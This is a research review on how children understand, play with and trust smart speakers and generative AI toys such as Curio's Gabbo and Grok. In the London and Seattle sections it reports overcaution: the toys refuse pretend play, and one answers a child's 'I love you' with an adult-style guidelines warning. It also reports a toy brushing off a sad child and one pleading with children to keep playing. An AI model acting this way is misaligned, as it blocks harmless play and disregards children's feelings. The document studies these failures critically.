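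The corrections are weak evidence that the children saw the toy as a person. When a toy denied a fact from the story, one child told it "you're lying", which suggests an intention to deceive, but the child may have been playing or using the nearest word for a false answer. Adults also correct chatbots by talking to them, because that is how chatbots work. A picture classifier can't respond to spoken corrections, so the children using Teachable Machine had to change its examples.

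Young people can understand a device better and still feel closer to it. After the teenagers in the study by Van Brummelen and colleagues had programmed Alexa, fewer of their descriptions of AI compared it to a human, yet they felt closer to Alexa than before. Those who had programmed more before the course also tended to see Alexa as more human-like. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022) found that 67% of children's longer written answers showed a changed view of conversational agents after the children had built some. That figure combines changes in different directions, so it does not show whether building the agents made them seem more or less like friends.

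ToyTalk gives good evidence that seven- to nine-year-olds can correct a chatbot when it departs from a character they designed, but little evidence that they learn why it fails. Xiao and colleagues suggest showing children which details the toy has saved, which are temporary and which the model has made up. If the toy forgot its name, a child could then look for the cause before correcting it again.

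## What changes when a child lives with a device, and how much comes from the parents?

Most of the experiments so far lasted less than an hour, and the longest courses lasted a few months, but a child may keep a talking device for years. The few studies of children who use a voice assistant at home suggest that with practice they get a reply more often. There is little evidence that practice gives them a more accurate idea of what the device is or makes them trust it more. Parents probably influence what their children think, but the study that compared parents and children most directly does not establish this.

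### Two weeks with a smart speaker

For the dissertation *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?* (2019), Lovato lent a Google Home Mini for about two weeks to each of 40 American families with a child aged 5 to 8 and no smart speaker at home. The families knew that Lovato could see a log of everything they said to it. A shorter paper with the same title, by Lovato, Piper and Wartella, covers 18 of the families, all with a child aged 5 or 6.

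In the 38 homes whose logs Lovato analysed, the children spoke to the speaker 143 times on average, and 68 of those were questions. About three-quarters of the questions came in the first seven days. Lovato suggests that by then the children had decided what the speaker could do for them. Use rose slightly on the last day, when some children asked a few final questions because the speaker was going away.

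If the children were learning how to talk to the speaker, it should have answered a larger share of their questions in the second week. The share that received a full answer rose from 48% to 52%, and the share that the software transcribed correctly fell from 91% to 86%, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a rough test, because the children asked far fewer questions in the second week. They may also have learned what they could in the first day or two, or moved on to harder questions.

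Practice could not have fixed many of the failures. The software transcribed about 90% of the children's questions correctly over the whole period but fully answered only half, and Lovato noticed that it had particular trouble with "why" and "how" questions. A six-year-old who had just heard that squirrels don't particularly like pumpkins asked why they eat them, and the speaker could not help. A five-year-old asked four times how paper is made. She got instructions for paper aeroplanes once and the same passage about wood pulp three times.

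Children asked some of the questions to test the speaker's memory, as the ToyTalk children did. One six-year-old girl taught the speaker her family's names and then checked several times a day whether it could still give them. She asked 66 questions about herself and her family, half of all such questions in the study.

### What the children thought of it afterwards

At the end, each child chose between two descriptions, such as friendly or not friendly, and then picked a smiling or frowning face to show how strongly they felt. The ratings ran from −3 to +3.

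| Is the speaker...? | Children who agreed (of 40) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 37 | 2.25 |
| Safe | 36 | 2.15 |
| Trustworthy | 36 | 1.94 |
| Funny | 30 | 0.95 |
| Smart | 23 | 1.45 |
| Alive | 22 | 0.20 |

More than half the children thought the speaker was alive, mostly because it could talk or sounded like a person. Few thought it was unsafe, and their reasons had little to do with privacy. One boy thought so because his older brother had found a program that made farting noises and was hard to stop. Two eight-year-old girls thought someone had hacked the speaker when a trivia game used a man's voice instead of the usual woman's.

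The children had also learned little about where the answers came from. Most of the five- and six-year-olds described what a person would do. One boy said, "I think she looks things up on her phone." Seven- and eight-year-olds more often mentioned computers, websites or Google, though they had different ideas of what those were. The speaker read out a website's name before many of its answers, but only one of the 40 children brought this up.

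For each additional year of age, children rated the speaker about 0.66 points smarter and about 0.33 points less friendly. Williams and colleagues found the opposite age pattern for intelligence with PopBots, where the youngest children were the most likely to say that robots were smarter than themselves. Lovato thinks the younger children were harder to impress because they relied on what they already knew, or thought they knew. In an early version of the study, Lovato asked families to show how they would look up a question such as why zebras have stripes. The five- and six-year-olds answered it themselves and lost interest in what their parents might find.

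Lovato collected these ratings only at the end, so we can't tell whether the speaker came to seem more or less alive to the children over the two weeks. After two weeks of daily access, they were unsure whether it was alive, just as most of the Scottish pupils were unsure whether a speaker could think despite owning one. Most families in Lovato's study were well off, with highly educated parents.

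### More replies, but the same beliefs

Oranç and Ruggeri, in *Alexa, let me ask you something different* (2021), compared children who already differed in their experience with voice assistants. They invited children at the Berlin Zoo to ask Alexa whatever they liked, and analysed the conversations of 43 of them, aged 3 to 10. The parents of 30 reported in a questionnaire how often their child used voice assistants and whether the family owned a smart speaker. Most of these 30 children had little experience.

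Among children of the same age, those with more experience got a response to a larger share of their questions. The relationship was fairly strong (a standardised coefficient of 0.48, where 0 would mean no relationship). But neither age nor experience predicted how many of Alexa's responses were relevant and correct. About half were. Others were wrong or required some working out, as when Alexa answered "How old are you?" with the date it became available.

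Children's questions also varied with their experience of voice assistants. Among the younger children, those with less experience were more likely to ask things Alexa could not know, such as "What is my sister's name?" Among the older ones, the less experienced switched topics more. Oranç and Ruggeri suggest that these children were exploring what Alexa could do, while experienced children kept to subjects they expected Alexa to handle.

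When Alexa gave a poor answer, older children were more likely than younger ones to move on to a different kind of question. Oranç and Ruggeri conclude that children become more sensitive to a device's limits "with age and familiarity", but they found no comparable effect of experience on this reaction.

They also asked the children what Alexa was like and scored the answers from 1 (it lacks the ability) to 3 (it has it). The average scores were 2.85 for truthfulness, 2.59 for intelligence and 1.63 for having emotions. None was significantly related to how much experience the child had. With at most 30 children, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and truthfulness was so near the top of the scale that experience could hardly have raised it. Flanagan and colleagues studied a larger sample and also detected no effect of the number of devices a child had used.

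### Why owners and non-owners are hard to compare

Even if children who own a smart speaker did think differently about it, the speaker might not be the reason. Families choose whether to buy one, and parents who distrust such devices keep them out of the house. Families who do buy one may have more money or like new technology more, and their children would hear it praised even without a speaker at home.

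Children's attitudes can also affect how much they use a device. A child who thinks Alexa is fun and friendly will talk to it more often, and will then appear in the data as an experienced user with a high opinion of Alexa. Similarly, the children at the zoo who got more responses may have been confident talkers who had used voice assistants more because they found them easy to use.

Children in different families can have different experiences with the same device. In Lovato's study, every home had the same model of speaker for roughly the same time, but it refused a larger share of questions from children whose parents had more education. Parents' education accounted for about a quarter of the variation in refusals. Lovato suggests that these children may have asked more complicated questions. A comparison of owners with non-owners would mix family differences like this with the effects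 of the speaker.

In a better study, researchers would lend devices to a random half of a group of willing families and ask every child the same questions before and after. None of the studies here did this. Lovato's came closest, because the researcher supplied the speakers, but it had no comparison group.

Even less is known about how children change as they live with generative AI. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, which reviews 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025, lists studies that follow children over time among the most pressing research needs. The review cites research in which more frequent users of a text chatbot saw it as more human-like. Chatbots may seem more human as people get to know them, or people who see them that way may use them more often.

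Results from smart speakers may not carry over to generative toys either. The speakers of 2019 usually could not follow a question that depended on the previous one. One boy heard how a freezer works, asked the name of the gas inside it, and got a general answer about oxygen. A generative toy can follow up on what a child has said and may remember it the next week. This gives the child one fewer way to discover that the device is unlike a person, and perhaps one fewer reason to get bored with it.

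### A mouse, a robot and 30 pairs of parents and children

In *How smart are the smart toys?*, Druga, Williams and colleagues (2018) set out to compare children's views of a machine's intelligence with their parents' views. They had noticed in a pilot that some children and parents gave very similar answers despite taking part separately.

The full study included 30 children aged 4 to 10 from the Boston area and 23 parents. Each child was paired with a parent, so parents of siblings were counted more than once. Everyone watched three videos of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze and three of the robot Cozmo doing the same. Both the mouse and the robot searched systematically in one video, wandered at random in another, and went straight to the cheese in the third. After each video, participants rated how smart the mouse or robot was from 1 to 5, and at the end they said which of the two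 was smarter. They also steered Cozmo through a LEGO maze using only the view from its camera.

In 21 of the 30 pairs, the parent and child chose the same one. This looks like strong agreement, but most people chose the robot, so many pairs would have agreed even if they had been strangers. The p-value for the parents' preference (0.0173) is what 17 out of 23 choosing the robot would give, or 74%. The children's preference was about as strong. If 74% of them also chose the robot, the expected rate of agreement between unrelated people would be:

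0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 0.62

That is between 18 and 19 pairs out of 30. The observed 21 is well within the range that chance would produce.

The six ratings are better evidence. Druga and colleagues calculated how far each child's ratings were from their parent's, and compared this with the distance between unrelated people. The ratings of children aged 8 to 10 were significantly closer to their parents' than unrelated people's ratings were to each other (p = 0.028). They were also significantly closer to their parents' than the ratings of children aged 4 to 7 were (p = 0.024). The younger children's distance from their parents did not differ significantly from the distance between unrelated people.

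Druga and colleagues conclude that by the age of eight, parents heavily influence how children judge a device's intelligence. But this age group had only ten children, and a simpler explanation is that eight- to ten-year-olds may rate things more as adults in general do, including adults they have never met. The pairs of unrelated children and parents included younger children, so they were not a fair comparison. A better test would compare each older child's ratings with those of other children's parents.

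The reasons people gave do not show a steady move towards the parents' way of thinking. These are the percentages of each group who mentioned each subject when describing the robot:

| What they mentioned | Ages 4–7 | Ages 8–10 | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its senses | 58% | 45% | 52% |
| Its strategy | 26% | 91% | 30% |
| How well or fast it did | 32% | 36% | 9% |
| Mental abilities, such as remembering | 37% | 0% | 35% |
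| What kind of thing it is or who controls it | 16% | 27% | 39% |
| Emotions or wants | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the younger children were closer than the older children to the parents in how they described the robot, but the older children were closer in how they described the mouse. If parents were passing on their way of thinking about machines, the older children should have been closer on the robot too.

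Druga and colleagues found very similar language between parent and child in ten of the 30 pairs. One nine-year-old thought the mouse was smarter because humans had programmed the robot, and the child's mother, interviewed separately, said the robot was "not smart because it's not alive". This is suggestive, but they do not report how often children sounded like other children's parents. Other pairs disagreed. A seven-year-old said that "robots are already smart", while the child's mother doubted that Cozmo was doing anything smart.

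Even if children's views do resemble their parents', that would not show who influenced whom. The resemblance could also come from sharing a home, its gadgets and its television programmes, or from children explaining technology to their parents. Experiments provide better evidence of influence. In Amsterdam, eight- and nine-year-olds changed their opinions of the NAO robot after an adult repeatedly told them what it lacked, so adults can influence such beliefs if they say enough. The maze study did not measure how much parents say to their children about machines.

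Children do not simply copy their parents' opinions. In *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?*, a study of 49 children and parents from several countries, the children found conversational agents significantly more human-like, warm and dependable than the parents did.

### What parents do while a child is using a device

Parents can help with a device without changing what a child believes about it. In the speaker study, a six-year-old asked when "the nearest snow storm" was and got no answer, so an adult rephrased the question to ask about the most recent one. Another parent suggested that a seven-year-old ask the speaker how it knew what it had just told him, which is a good question to teach a child to ask, although the speaker couldn't answer it.

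Having a parent nearby may also make an unfamiliar device less unsettling. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, 23 children aged 5 and 6 told stories with Fluffo, an on-screen red panda that ran on GPT-4. Children who believed more strongly that Fluffo could see and hear tended to have more activity in a brain region for thinking about other minds when alone with the chatbot, but less when a parent joined in. Children with more of this activity when alone tended to report feeling more scared at the end.

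The researchers suggest that a parent helps some children make sense of a new kind of partner. But the session with both Fluffo and the parent always came last, when the children had already got used to Fluffo or grown tired. Only 18 children provided usable brain data, and the finding about fear came from an exploratory analysis. Changing the order of the sessions would show whether the parent made the difference.

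### What parents hope for and fear

Parents are making decisions about these devices with little research to go on. In a survey cited in the Fluffo study, nearly a third of American parents of children up to age 8 said in early 2025 that their child had used AI for school-related learning. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten American parents, each with at least one child aged 4 to 15, about the idea of a chatbot that would join in children's pretend play. They also showed the parents storyboards of two difficult situations. The parents' views of the chatbot were not based on seeing their children use it.

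Five of the ten parents were against their children using such a chatbot. Three wanted to take part in the play themselves, and two first wanted to know much more about how it worked. Even so, six thought it could enrich play as a toy or play partner, and seven thought it could take some work off parents. Several found pretend play exhausting, and one mother recalled the "mental energy" it took to think like a child. A parent could, for example, ask the chatbot for story ideas and then make up the story with the child.

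They were most worried about relationships. Nine of the ten feared that the chatbot could weaken children's relationships with people, especially if a child became attached to it, and eight feared that it would compete with human company. They disagreed about whether it could teach social skills. One parent imagined a child who finds socialising difficult having "healthy disagreements" with it to practise for real ones. Another thought this would never work because "They'll just do anything you say." A company could build either kind of chatbot, so whether it can teach social skills may depend on whether the company trains it to agree with the child.

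The parents wanted strong limits on content, and many wanted to adjust the chatbot to their own child. One asked for an alert if the conversation left the story or the child showed unusually strong feelings, good or bad. Another wanted sliders that showed the model's assumptions about the user, so that it could not suddenly treat a child as an adult. One mother, who works with children with language difficulties, said that no safeguard would make her trust the chatbot fully, but that there was little else she would trust fully either.

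Nearly all of these requests create work for the parent, who has to choose the settings, read the summaries and respond to the alerts. Four of the ten parents hoped the chatbot would keep a child busy while they did something else, but the parents also thought safe use required an adult to be present or to keep a close watch. One parent said her children used electronic reading books only for the fun of pressing the buttons, unless she sat down and talked with them about the story. She expected AI play to need the same attention.

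Ten interviews cannot show how common these views are. Nine of the parents had graduate or professional degrees, seven had household incomes of at least $150,000, and two worked on AI. Parents with less money or less flexible hours may place more value on a toy that occupies a child, and may have less time to supervise it. Oh and colleagues also found that some parents felt guilty about the idea of handing play over to an AI. One said, "I'm not doing my job if there's an AI doing it instead?"

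## What happens when young children play with generative AI toys?

The parents who worried about AI in pretend play were judging only from storyboards. In two other studies, one in London with three- to five-year-olds and one in Seattle with six- to eleven-year-olds, researchers watched children play with generative AI toys that families can buy. Children in both studies were curious and often affectionate at first, but the toys frequently missed what they said, confused one speaker with another or turned down invitations to pretend.

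There was almost no earlier research to build on. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys*, part of the London project, narrowed 346 search results to seven studies of toys for children aged five and under. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports that all seven came out between 2019 and 2022, before language models were in wide use, and that only one of the toys was on sale. In October 2026, Xiao and colleagues still described research on children's actual play with generative toys as limited.

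### Fourteen children and Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, developmental psychologists at the University of Cambridge, ran the London study as part of a year-long project called AI in the Early Years. In spring 2025 they filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, Curio's soft robot, at children's centres. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to prompt conversation. The project focused on areas of high disadvantage because a child-poverty charity had commissioned it. The researchers also surveyed people who work with under-fives, and held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities.

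The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes five kinds of failure. Only one has a direct explanation. The causes suggested below for the other four are inferences from how AI toys generally turn speech into text and text into a reply.

Gabbo sometimes did not respond when children interrupted it, and several became visibly frustrated when it did not seem to be listening. WIRED's *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* (2026) explains that the toy's microphone was not active while the toy spoke. This disrupted games such as counting, in which each player has to hear the other's number. A toy's speaker sits close to its microphone, so if the microphone stayed on, the toy could transcribe its own voice. Smart speakers avoid this with echo cancellation, which subtracts the sound a device is playing from the sound it picks up. Turning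 the microphone off is simpler, but the toy then misses whatever the child says during a reply. The toy may also interrupt the child, because software often treats a short silence as the end of a turn, and three-year-olds pause mid-sentence to look for a word.

The toy also mistook parents' voices for the child's. When one parent told a child "You're sad", Gabbo responded cheerfully, as if the parent had been talking to it. A transcript of "You're sad" doesn't show who said it or to whom. Some software can tell voices apart, but the toy would still have to work out which remarks were meant for it. People do this partly by noticing where the speaker is looking, which a transcript doesn't record.

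The best-known failure involved a three-year-old boy, Joshua. According to an opinion article on the news site Common Dreams, he asked Gabbo several times whether it was sad, and it eventually said that it felt great and asked what was on his mind. He said, "I'm sad." Gabbo answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." The Cambridge researchers say the toy misheard him, and the wording supports this, because the reply would have been a sensible answer to "Are you sad?", the question Joshua had just been repeating. But the toy's instructions may have contributed too. Gupta and Hsu told their prototype to be warm and to steer away from upsetting topics, and a model with similar instructions might brush past sadness even when the transcript is accurate. Whatever the cause, the Cambridge researchers note that the reply may have signalled to Joshua that his sadness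 was unimportant. The cause matters to a manufacturer because better speech recognition would not fix a bad instruction.

A five-year-old girl kissed Gabbo and said that she loved it. The toy answered with a "friendly reminder" that interactions should "adhere to the guidelines provided", then asked how she "would like to proceed", wording that sounds meant for an adult at work. This looks like the result of a safety filter. A filter meant to block romantic or sexual talk could easily react to "I love you", since a small child and an adult use the same words. The toy would then have read out a stock warning that nobody had rewritten for children. Or the language model may have composed the notice itself after receiving some instruction about guidelines. Either way, a safeguard worked roughly as intended but produced a reply that made no sense to the child it was meant to protect.

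The last failure concerned make-believe. A three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, and it said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject.

### Why a toy turns down a present

Language models are good at make-believe. Almost any of them will play a dragon receiving a gift if asked, and will describe unwrapping it and exclaim over the contents. Gabbo's answer therefore probably came from training or instructions that discourage a model from claiming a body or abilities it lacks. "I can't do that" is the right reply when an adult asks a chatbot to post a letter, but in a child's game it treats a pretend request as a real one.

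The same thing happened with other games. When children asked Gabbo to hold a cushion or pretend to be asleep, it said it couldn't. *AI Toys Are Entering Early Childhood* (Aniefuna) describes how three-year-old Evie tried to put Gabbo to bed. It kept saying that it did not need sleep and was always ready to play. Evie suggested it rest for a while and play again the next day, and when that did not work, she offered it a present. She lost interest after 15 minutes.

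Brookings' *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* includes one writer's recollection of two children, aged 5 and 6, tying a bow on a talking soft toy and tucking it into a doll's bed beside their stuffed animals, as they would have with any other toy. An anecdote about one family is slight evidence, but it suggests that children can pretend with a toy even if it doesn't play along. Gabbo's replies can contradict them, though, so Evie might have found it easier to pretend with a silent toy.

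Goodacre also wants toys to have what she calls "relational integrity", meaning that they should make clear they are computers, without life or feelings. This conflicts somewhat with better pretend play, since a toy that yawns and says goodnight implies that it is sleepy. But a parent who pretends to open an invisible present deceives nobody, because both players know the rules. A toy could also ask "What's inside?", which would continue the game without claiming anything about the toy. One of the toys in Seattle came close to this when a child asked whether it liked swimming. It said that it couldn't swim but would love to if it could.

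Pretend play did sometimes succeed. WIRED describes a rocket countdown in which Gabbo and a child took turns. Goodacre speculates that this worked because the toy had proposed the game, whereas children had proposed the other games. That would fit how language models work, because a game the model has started is already part of the text it continues. A countdown is also unusually easy, since each turn is one short, predictable word. If Goodacre is right, a child gets to pretend mainly by accepting the toy's suggestions, and misses the bargaining over roles, such as who is the chef and who is the customer, that makes up much of pretend play between children.

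A toy that is very good at make-believe would raise other worries. Kitty Hamilton, who co-founded the British campaign group Set@16, told WIRED she was horrified at the thought of a toy suggesting that a child fly out of the window. A manufacturer avoids that risk by making its toy respond literally, but this leads to conversations like Evie's.

### Playing with more than one person

Goodacre told WIRED that children of this age tend to bring their parents into the game rather than play alone. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the project's paper on the filmed sessions, reports that the children wanted to include others and that the toy had difficulty with this. Goodacre called turn-taking between child, parent and toy "virtually impossible".

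This follows from the faults already described. With three players, more people speak while the microphone is off, and more of the speech it picks up is not meant for the toy. A chatbot's basic format is also built for one user and one assistant. Unless the manufacturer adds a way to label speakers, the toy treats everyone in the room as one user.

In the Seattle study, a girl called Nina introduced herself to Grem, another of Curio's toys. When Ivy, another girl in her group, later asked Grem whether it liked swimming in the dump, it called her Nina. The children in Seattle also put Gabbo and Grok side by side to see whether they would chat. This was a reasonable thing to expect because Curio's toys mention one another as friends, but neither toy's remarks answered the other's.

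### What parents and educators hoped for

Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge project thought AI toys could help children develop communication skills. Some parents were enthusiastic about the learning potential, and one said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, the paper on the survey, focus groups and workshop, reports that people who worked with young children were more wary. They saw a possible role for the toys in helping children's language but feared unknown effects, particularly on privacy and safeguarding. In the survey, 69% said their sector needed more guidance, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children.

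These are expectations, and nobody in the project tested children's language before and after they used a toy. The hope is plausible, since a toy that answers gives a child a reason to talk and can supply new words. But Goodacre points out that children up to five are also learning how conversation works, including when to speak and when to wait. She described Gabbo's turn-taking as "not human". One parent worried that long use of such a toy would change the way their child spoke. A toy might teach vocabulary well but conversation badly, so a useful trial would have to measure the two separately.

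When the project began, the University of Cambridge's *New project aims to understand how AI smart toys affect disadvantage* (2025) said the researchers would also examine whether such toys narrow or widen the gap between disadvantaged children and their peers. Some educators feared that the toys' price alone would widen the gap. The project could not fully answer its question because it had no comparison group from better-off families for the 14 children it filmed.

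Curio told WIRED that it welcomed independent research, and that misunderstandings and limits in imaginative play were areas where the technology was still improving.

### Getting to know the toys in Seattle

For the University of Washington study, Dangol and colleagues invited eight children to two sessions in October 2025. (UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) places the sessions in the summer.) The children belonged to KidsTeam UW, a group in which children and adult researchers design technology together. Three used AI every day, one had never used it, and another wasn't sure. In each session, they had 45 minutes to play with the toys and do design activities. They worked in groups of two or three with one of Curio's three toys, Gabbo, Grem or Grok, which have different personalities but run the same software. The researchers collected about 262 minutes of video, the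 children's notes and the conversation logs from Curio's app.

The children started by asking the toy its name, birthday and favourite things, as they might a new classmate. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and Ivy hugged it. A boy called Logan announced that they knew three things about the toy, but Ivy said they knew four, because they had also learned that it didn't know Taylor Swift. She also asked Gabbo for its phone number and was disappointed that it had none, because she wanted it to be able to call them.

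The children then tested how the toy responded to touch. Elias tickled a toy's toes, but it only told him that it could not be tickled. He said later that he wished it would laugh. The younger children in London were also curious about what Gabbo could perceive. It is natural to tickle a soft toy with feet, and a child has no way of knowing that it can only hear.

### "Go to sleep"

The researchers had told the children that the phrase "go to sleep" would end a conversation. Elias tried "Go to bed", and then asked whether the toy could go to bed "for like two seconds". The toy kept offering things to do. He then told it he just wanted it to go to sleep right now, but that failed too. An adult had to help before the toy shut down, and Elias complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

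A language model can easily interpret "go to bed", but it probably did not control the toy's off switch. If separate software checks for one exact phrase, everything else goes to the model as conversation, and the model keeps talking. Elias's last attempt did contain the right words, so either the phrase had to be said on its own or the toy was speaking at the time and could not pick up his voice. Evie, in London, wanted a pretend bedtime but got a factual statement about sleep, so a toy that went quiet would have pleased both children.

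Other breakdowns happened when the toy lost track of the conversation. When Nina asked Grem for a story and told it to continue, it either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. Dangol and colleagues describe such lines as scripted. They resemble Hello Barbie's all-purpose replies, and a generative toy may need them when its transcript of the child's speech is empty. Nina could not tell whether Grem was asleep, thinking or broken. She shook it, asked whether it was awake, and decided, "Yeah, this thing does not work." When children asked for music, a toy sometimes told them to use Curio's app. Two boys, Joon and Malik, described this as "advertising".

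The children persisted. They repeated themselves, spoke louder, held the toy close to their faces, and shook it or banged it on the head. When an unwanted song came on, Joon politely asked for a different one, then said "stop", and finally "go to sleep". Elias and his partner Owen tried "Stop. You're arrested." Giving way eventually worked for them. The toy kept offering something funny, so they asked it for jokes, and it told one about a rocket school.

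The children who designed characters with ToyTalk had also corrected their toys by talking to them, but they could open the settings too, while these children had only their voices and hands. Joon and Malik said Alexa "interrupts less" and "responds faster" than the toy. When a researcher asked about an Alexa with a stuffed body, Joon said that would be fine. The boys objected to the toy's timing, which depends at least as much on microphones and processing speed as on how capable the language model is.

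### From quizzes to insults

After the breakdowns, the children began using many of their questions to test the toys. Joon and Logan gave a toy harder and harder sums until Joon asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5". The toy said it wasn't sure what he was asking, and Joon cheered. Elias told Grok, "I'm smarter than you". When it agreed that he was really smart, he called it fake. He then said that he was in college and the toy was in pre-kindergarten. Grok cheerfully accepted this, mixed up who was in which, and suggested fun stories and games.

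Teasing tested the toys better than arithmetic did, because they could multiply but did not recognise that the children were making fun of them. When asked about chocolate on its face, one toy replied that its favourite candy was the child. The transcript is again part of the problem, because it leaves out the tone of voice and the other children's laughter, which convey most of the mockery.

The teasing became harsher. Children called the toys ugly and dumb, and Ivy joked about throwing one into the ocean. Logan accused his toy of being evil. When it denied this, he asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" and the toy conceded the point. Joon said several times that he wanted to kill Grok, which the toy misheard as "killing rocks".

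Dangol and colleagues argue that the toys encouraged the children's insults. The toys responded with affirmation, apology or a change of subject, so the children faced no consequences when they went further. Another child would have objected or walked away. The researchers suggest that toys might set boundaries or show discomfort, so that children get some of the feedback a playmate would give.

The explanation is reasonable but untested, because none of the toys objected. A toy that protested might have stopped the children, or it might have been funnier to tease. Frustration is at least as likely a cause. Joon said he was punishing Grok because it "did not work" and "did not listen". The children were also in groups, where insults get laughs. Children treat ordinary soft toys roughly too. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, preschoolers did so far more often with a stuffed dog than with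 a robot one. The proposal also conflicts somewhat with Goodacre's relational integrity, since a toy that shows hurt would be displaying a feeling it doesn't have. Having the toy say "I don't like that game, let's stop" comes close to the same problem, but "That's not a kind thing to say" avoids it.

### How the children finished the comic strips

The researchers also gave the children comic strips that stopped at an awkward moment and asked them to draw, write or say what happened next. There were seven strips, and each child completed at least three.

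In one scenario, a child tells the toy a secret and the toy later mentions it in front of the family. Elias drew himself confronting the toy and then putting it in the trash. Ivy thought the toy should apologise. She left it alone in the playroom and decided not to tell it any more secrets.

In another strip, the toy has forgotten the child's school friends and offers to remember more with a paid subscription. Sofia accepted its excuse that a long time had passed since the school year, but questioned the price: "ok good point but would I really need to pay $4.99 a month?" She was bargaining with the toy, which Dangol and colleagues read as giving it some say in the matter. She may also have addressed the toy because it was the only other character in the scene.

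In the strip about a damaged toy, a parent repairs it, and its voice then comes from a different soft toy. This is perhaps the most interesting of the seven strips, because children's endings could show whether they think the friend is the body or the voice, but the paper does not report how any child finished it.

When a toy told a familiar story wrongly, Ivy kept prompting it until she got the right version, about a robot sailing across the Milky Way, while Joon had the toy thrown into the ocean and wrote that "Grok is overpriced". In a comic strip where the toy called a crying child a cry baby, Sofia tried talking to it and then went to her sister for help.

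The adults wrote a failure into every strip, so the number of angry endings is weak evidence of how children expect life with a toy to go. The differences between the endings are more informative. When the toy revealed a secret, one child threw it away, while another kept it but changed what she would tell it. The second response requires a child to think about what the toy does with information.

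### Different ages in different settings

The younger children hugged and kissed Gabbo and tried to include it in their games, while the older ones investigated their toys and then became hostile toward them. Age may not explain this difference, because nearly everything else differed between the two groups too.

| | Cambridge study | Washington study |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 14, aged 3 to 5 | 8, aged 6 to 11 |
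| Date of sessions | Spring 2025 | October 2025 |
| Toys | Gabbo | Gabbo, Grem and Grok |
| Place | London children's centres | University campus in Seattle |
| Company | A parent | One or two other children, with adult researchers |
| Background | Areas of high disadvantage | Members of a technology design group |
| Task | Play, then an interview with drawing | Play, listing likes and dislikes, comic strips |

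A five-year-old sitting beside a parent has less reason to call a toy ugly than an eight-year-old in front of friends. The Seattle children were also used to criticising technology, and the researchers asked them for dislikes and design ideas. A study would have to observe both age groups alone and with friends to separate the effects of age and setting. Older children could also be affectionate, as Ivy's hug shows.

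These studies included so few children that they can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. One child received a notice about guidelines after saying "I love you", which shows that a toy on sale could respond that way. Even if the 14 children had been a random sample, one case in 14 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 34%. The absence of a problem is even weaker evidence. For example, none of the London children heard Gabbo plead with them to keep playing, as Grok did with consumer testers. But if 19% of children would hear such a plea, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that no child in a group of 14 heard it (0.81^14 ≈ 0.05). In a group of eight, the chance would be the same if 31% of children would hear it.

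Some findings are more reliable than these numbers suggest because they appeared in both studies, which took place on different continents, about six months apart, with children of different ages. In both, the toys did not hear children when the toys themselves were talking, and could not keep track of who was speaking. These faults are in the product, so they depend little on which children took part. They do depend on the manufacturer, however, and both studies used Curio's toys, although the Cambridge project had originally planned to observe several kinds. A software update could also have removed any of these faults since 2025.

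Neither group of researchers saw what happens after the novelty wears off. Jason Yip, who directs KidsTeam UW, told UW News that nobody knows how long children will want to play with such toys. Evie stopped after 15 minutes, while Elias and Owen had begun to adapt to theirs by the end. The Cambridge and Washington researchers both call for studies that follow children for longer.

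## Do children believe what a device tells them, and do what it says?

Young children tend to believe what a talking device tells them about facts, and many would rather ask a device than a person. Most stop believing it once they can see it is wrong. The evidence that a device can change what children say about right and wrong is weaker. In the one experiment here that tested obedience, a talking doll could not get children to disobey an adult's instruction.

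A device can influence a child's beliefs, judgements or actions without influencing all three. A child might believe a toy that says whales are fish, but ignore it when it says that teasing is fine. A child might also open a box because a toy suggested it, without believing anything new.

### Whom children ask

When children believe some sources over others, psychologists call it selective trust. In the usual test, someone names familiar objects either correctly or wrongly, for example by calling a ball a shoe. The researcher then checks whether the child accepts that person's names for objects the child has never seen. In another version, the child chooses which of two sources to ask.

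Noles, Danovitch and Shafto (2015) reported in *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants* that four-year-olds preferred to ask a person, while five-year-olds were moving towards the technological source. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) reports two studies, each with 40 children aged 4 or 5 and 40 aged 7 or 8. The older the children were, the more they favoured a voice assistant for facts and a person for personal information about the experimenter, who was that person's friend. Having a voice assistant at home made no difference to whom they chose to ask. Children also remembered statements better when they had accepted them, so a child who believes a wrong answer may be more likely to remember it.

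In the study of Alexa and the Roomba, older children credited the devices with less of a mind, so trust in a device's facts can grow while belief in its mind declines. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025) found a likely reason in *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, which offered 164 children aged 7 to 10 a choice between Google and a person. Children of all these ages preferred Google for questions about past events, and trust in it for current events rose with age. The children doubted either source could predict the future, but still leaned towards Google. Many explained that it had access to a wide range of information. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) reports that by age 7, children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a teacher, parent or friend.

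Health is an exception. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children’s Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would consult about their own health. The children chose a doctor over an AI chatbot 98% of the time, but an ordinary grown-up over a chatbot only 60% of the time.

SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment at Uppsala University by Kim Astor and colleagues, in which children aged 6 and 8 could put each of 21 questions either to their own parent, by phone, or to ChatGPT's voice mode. They chose ChatGPT more often for questions about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot without speaking.

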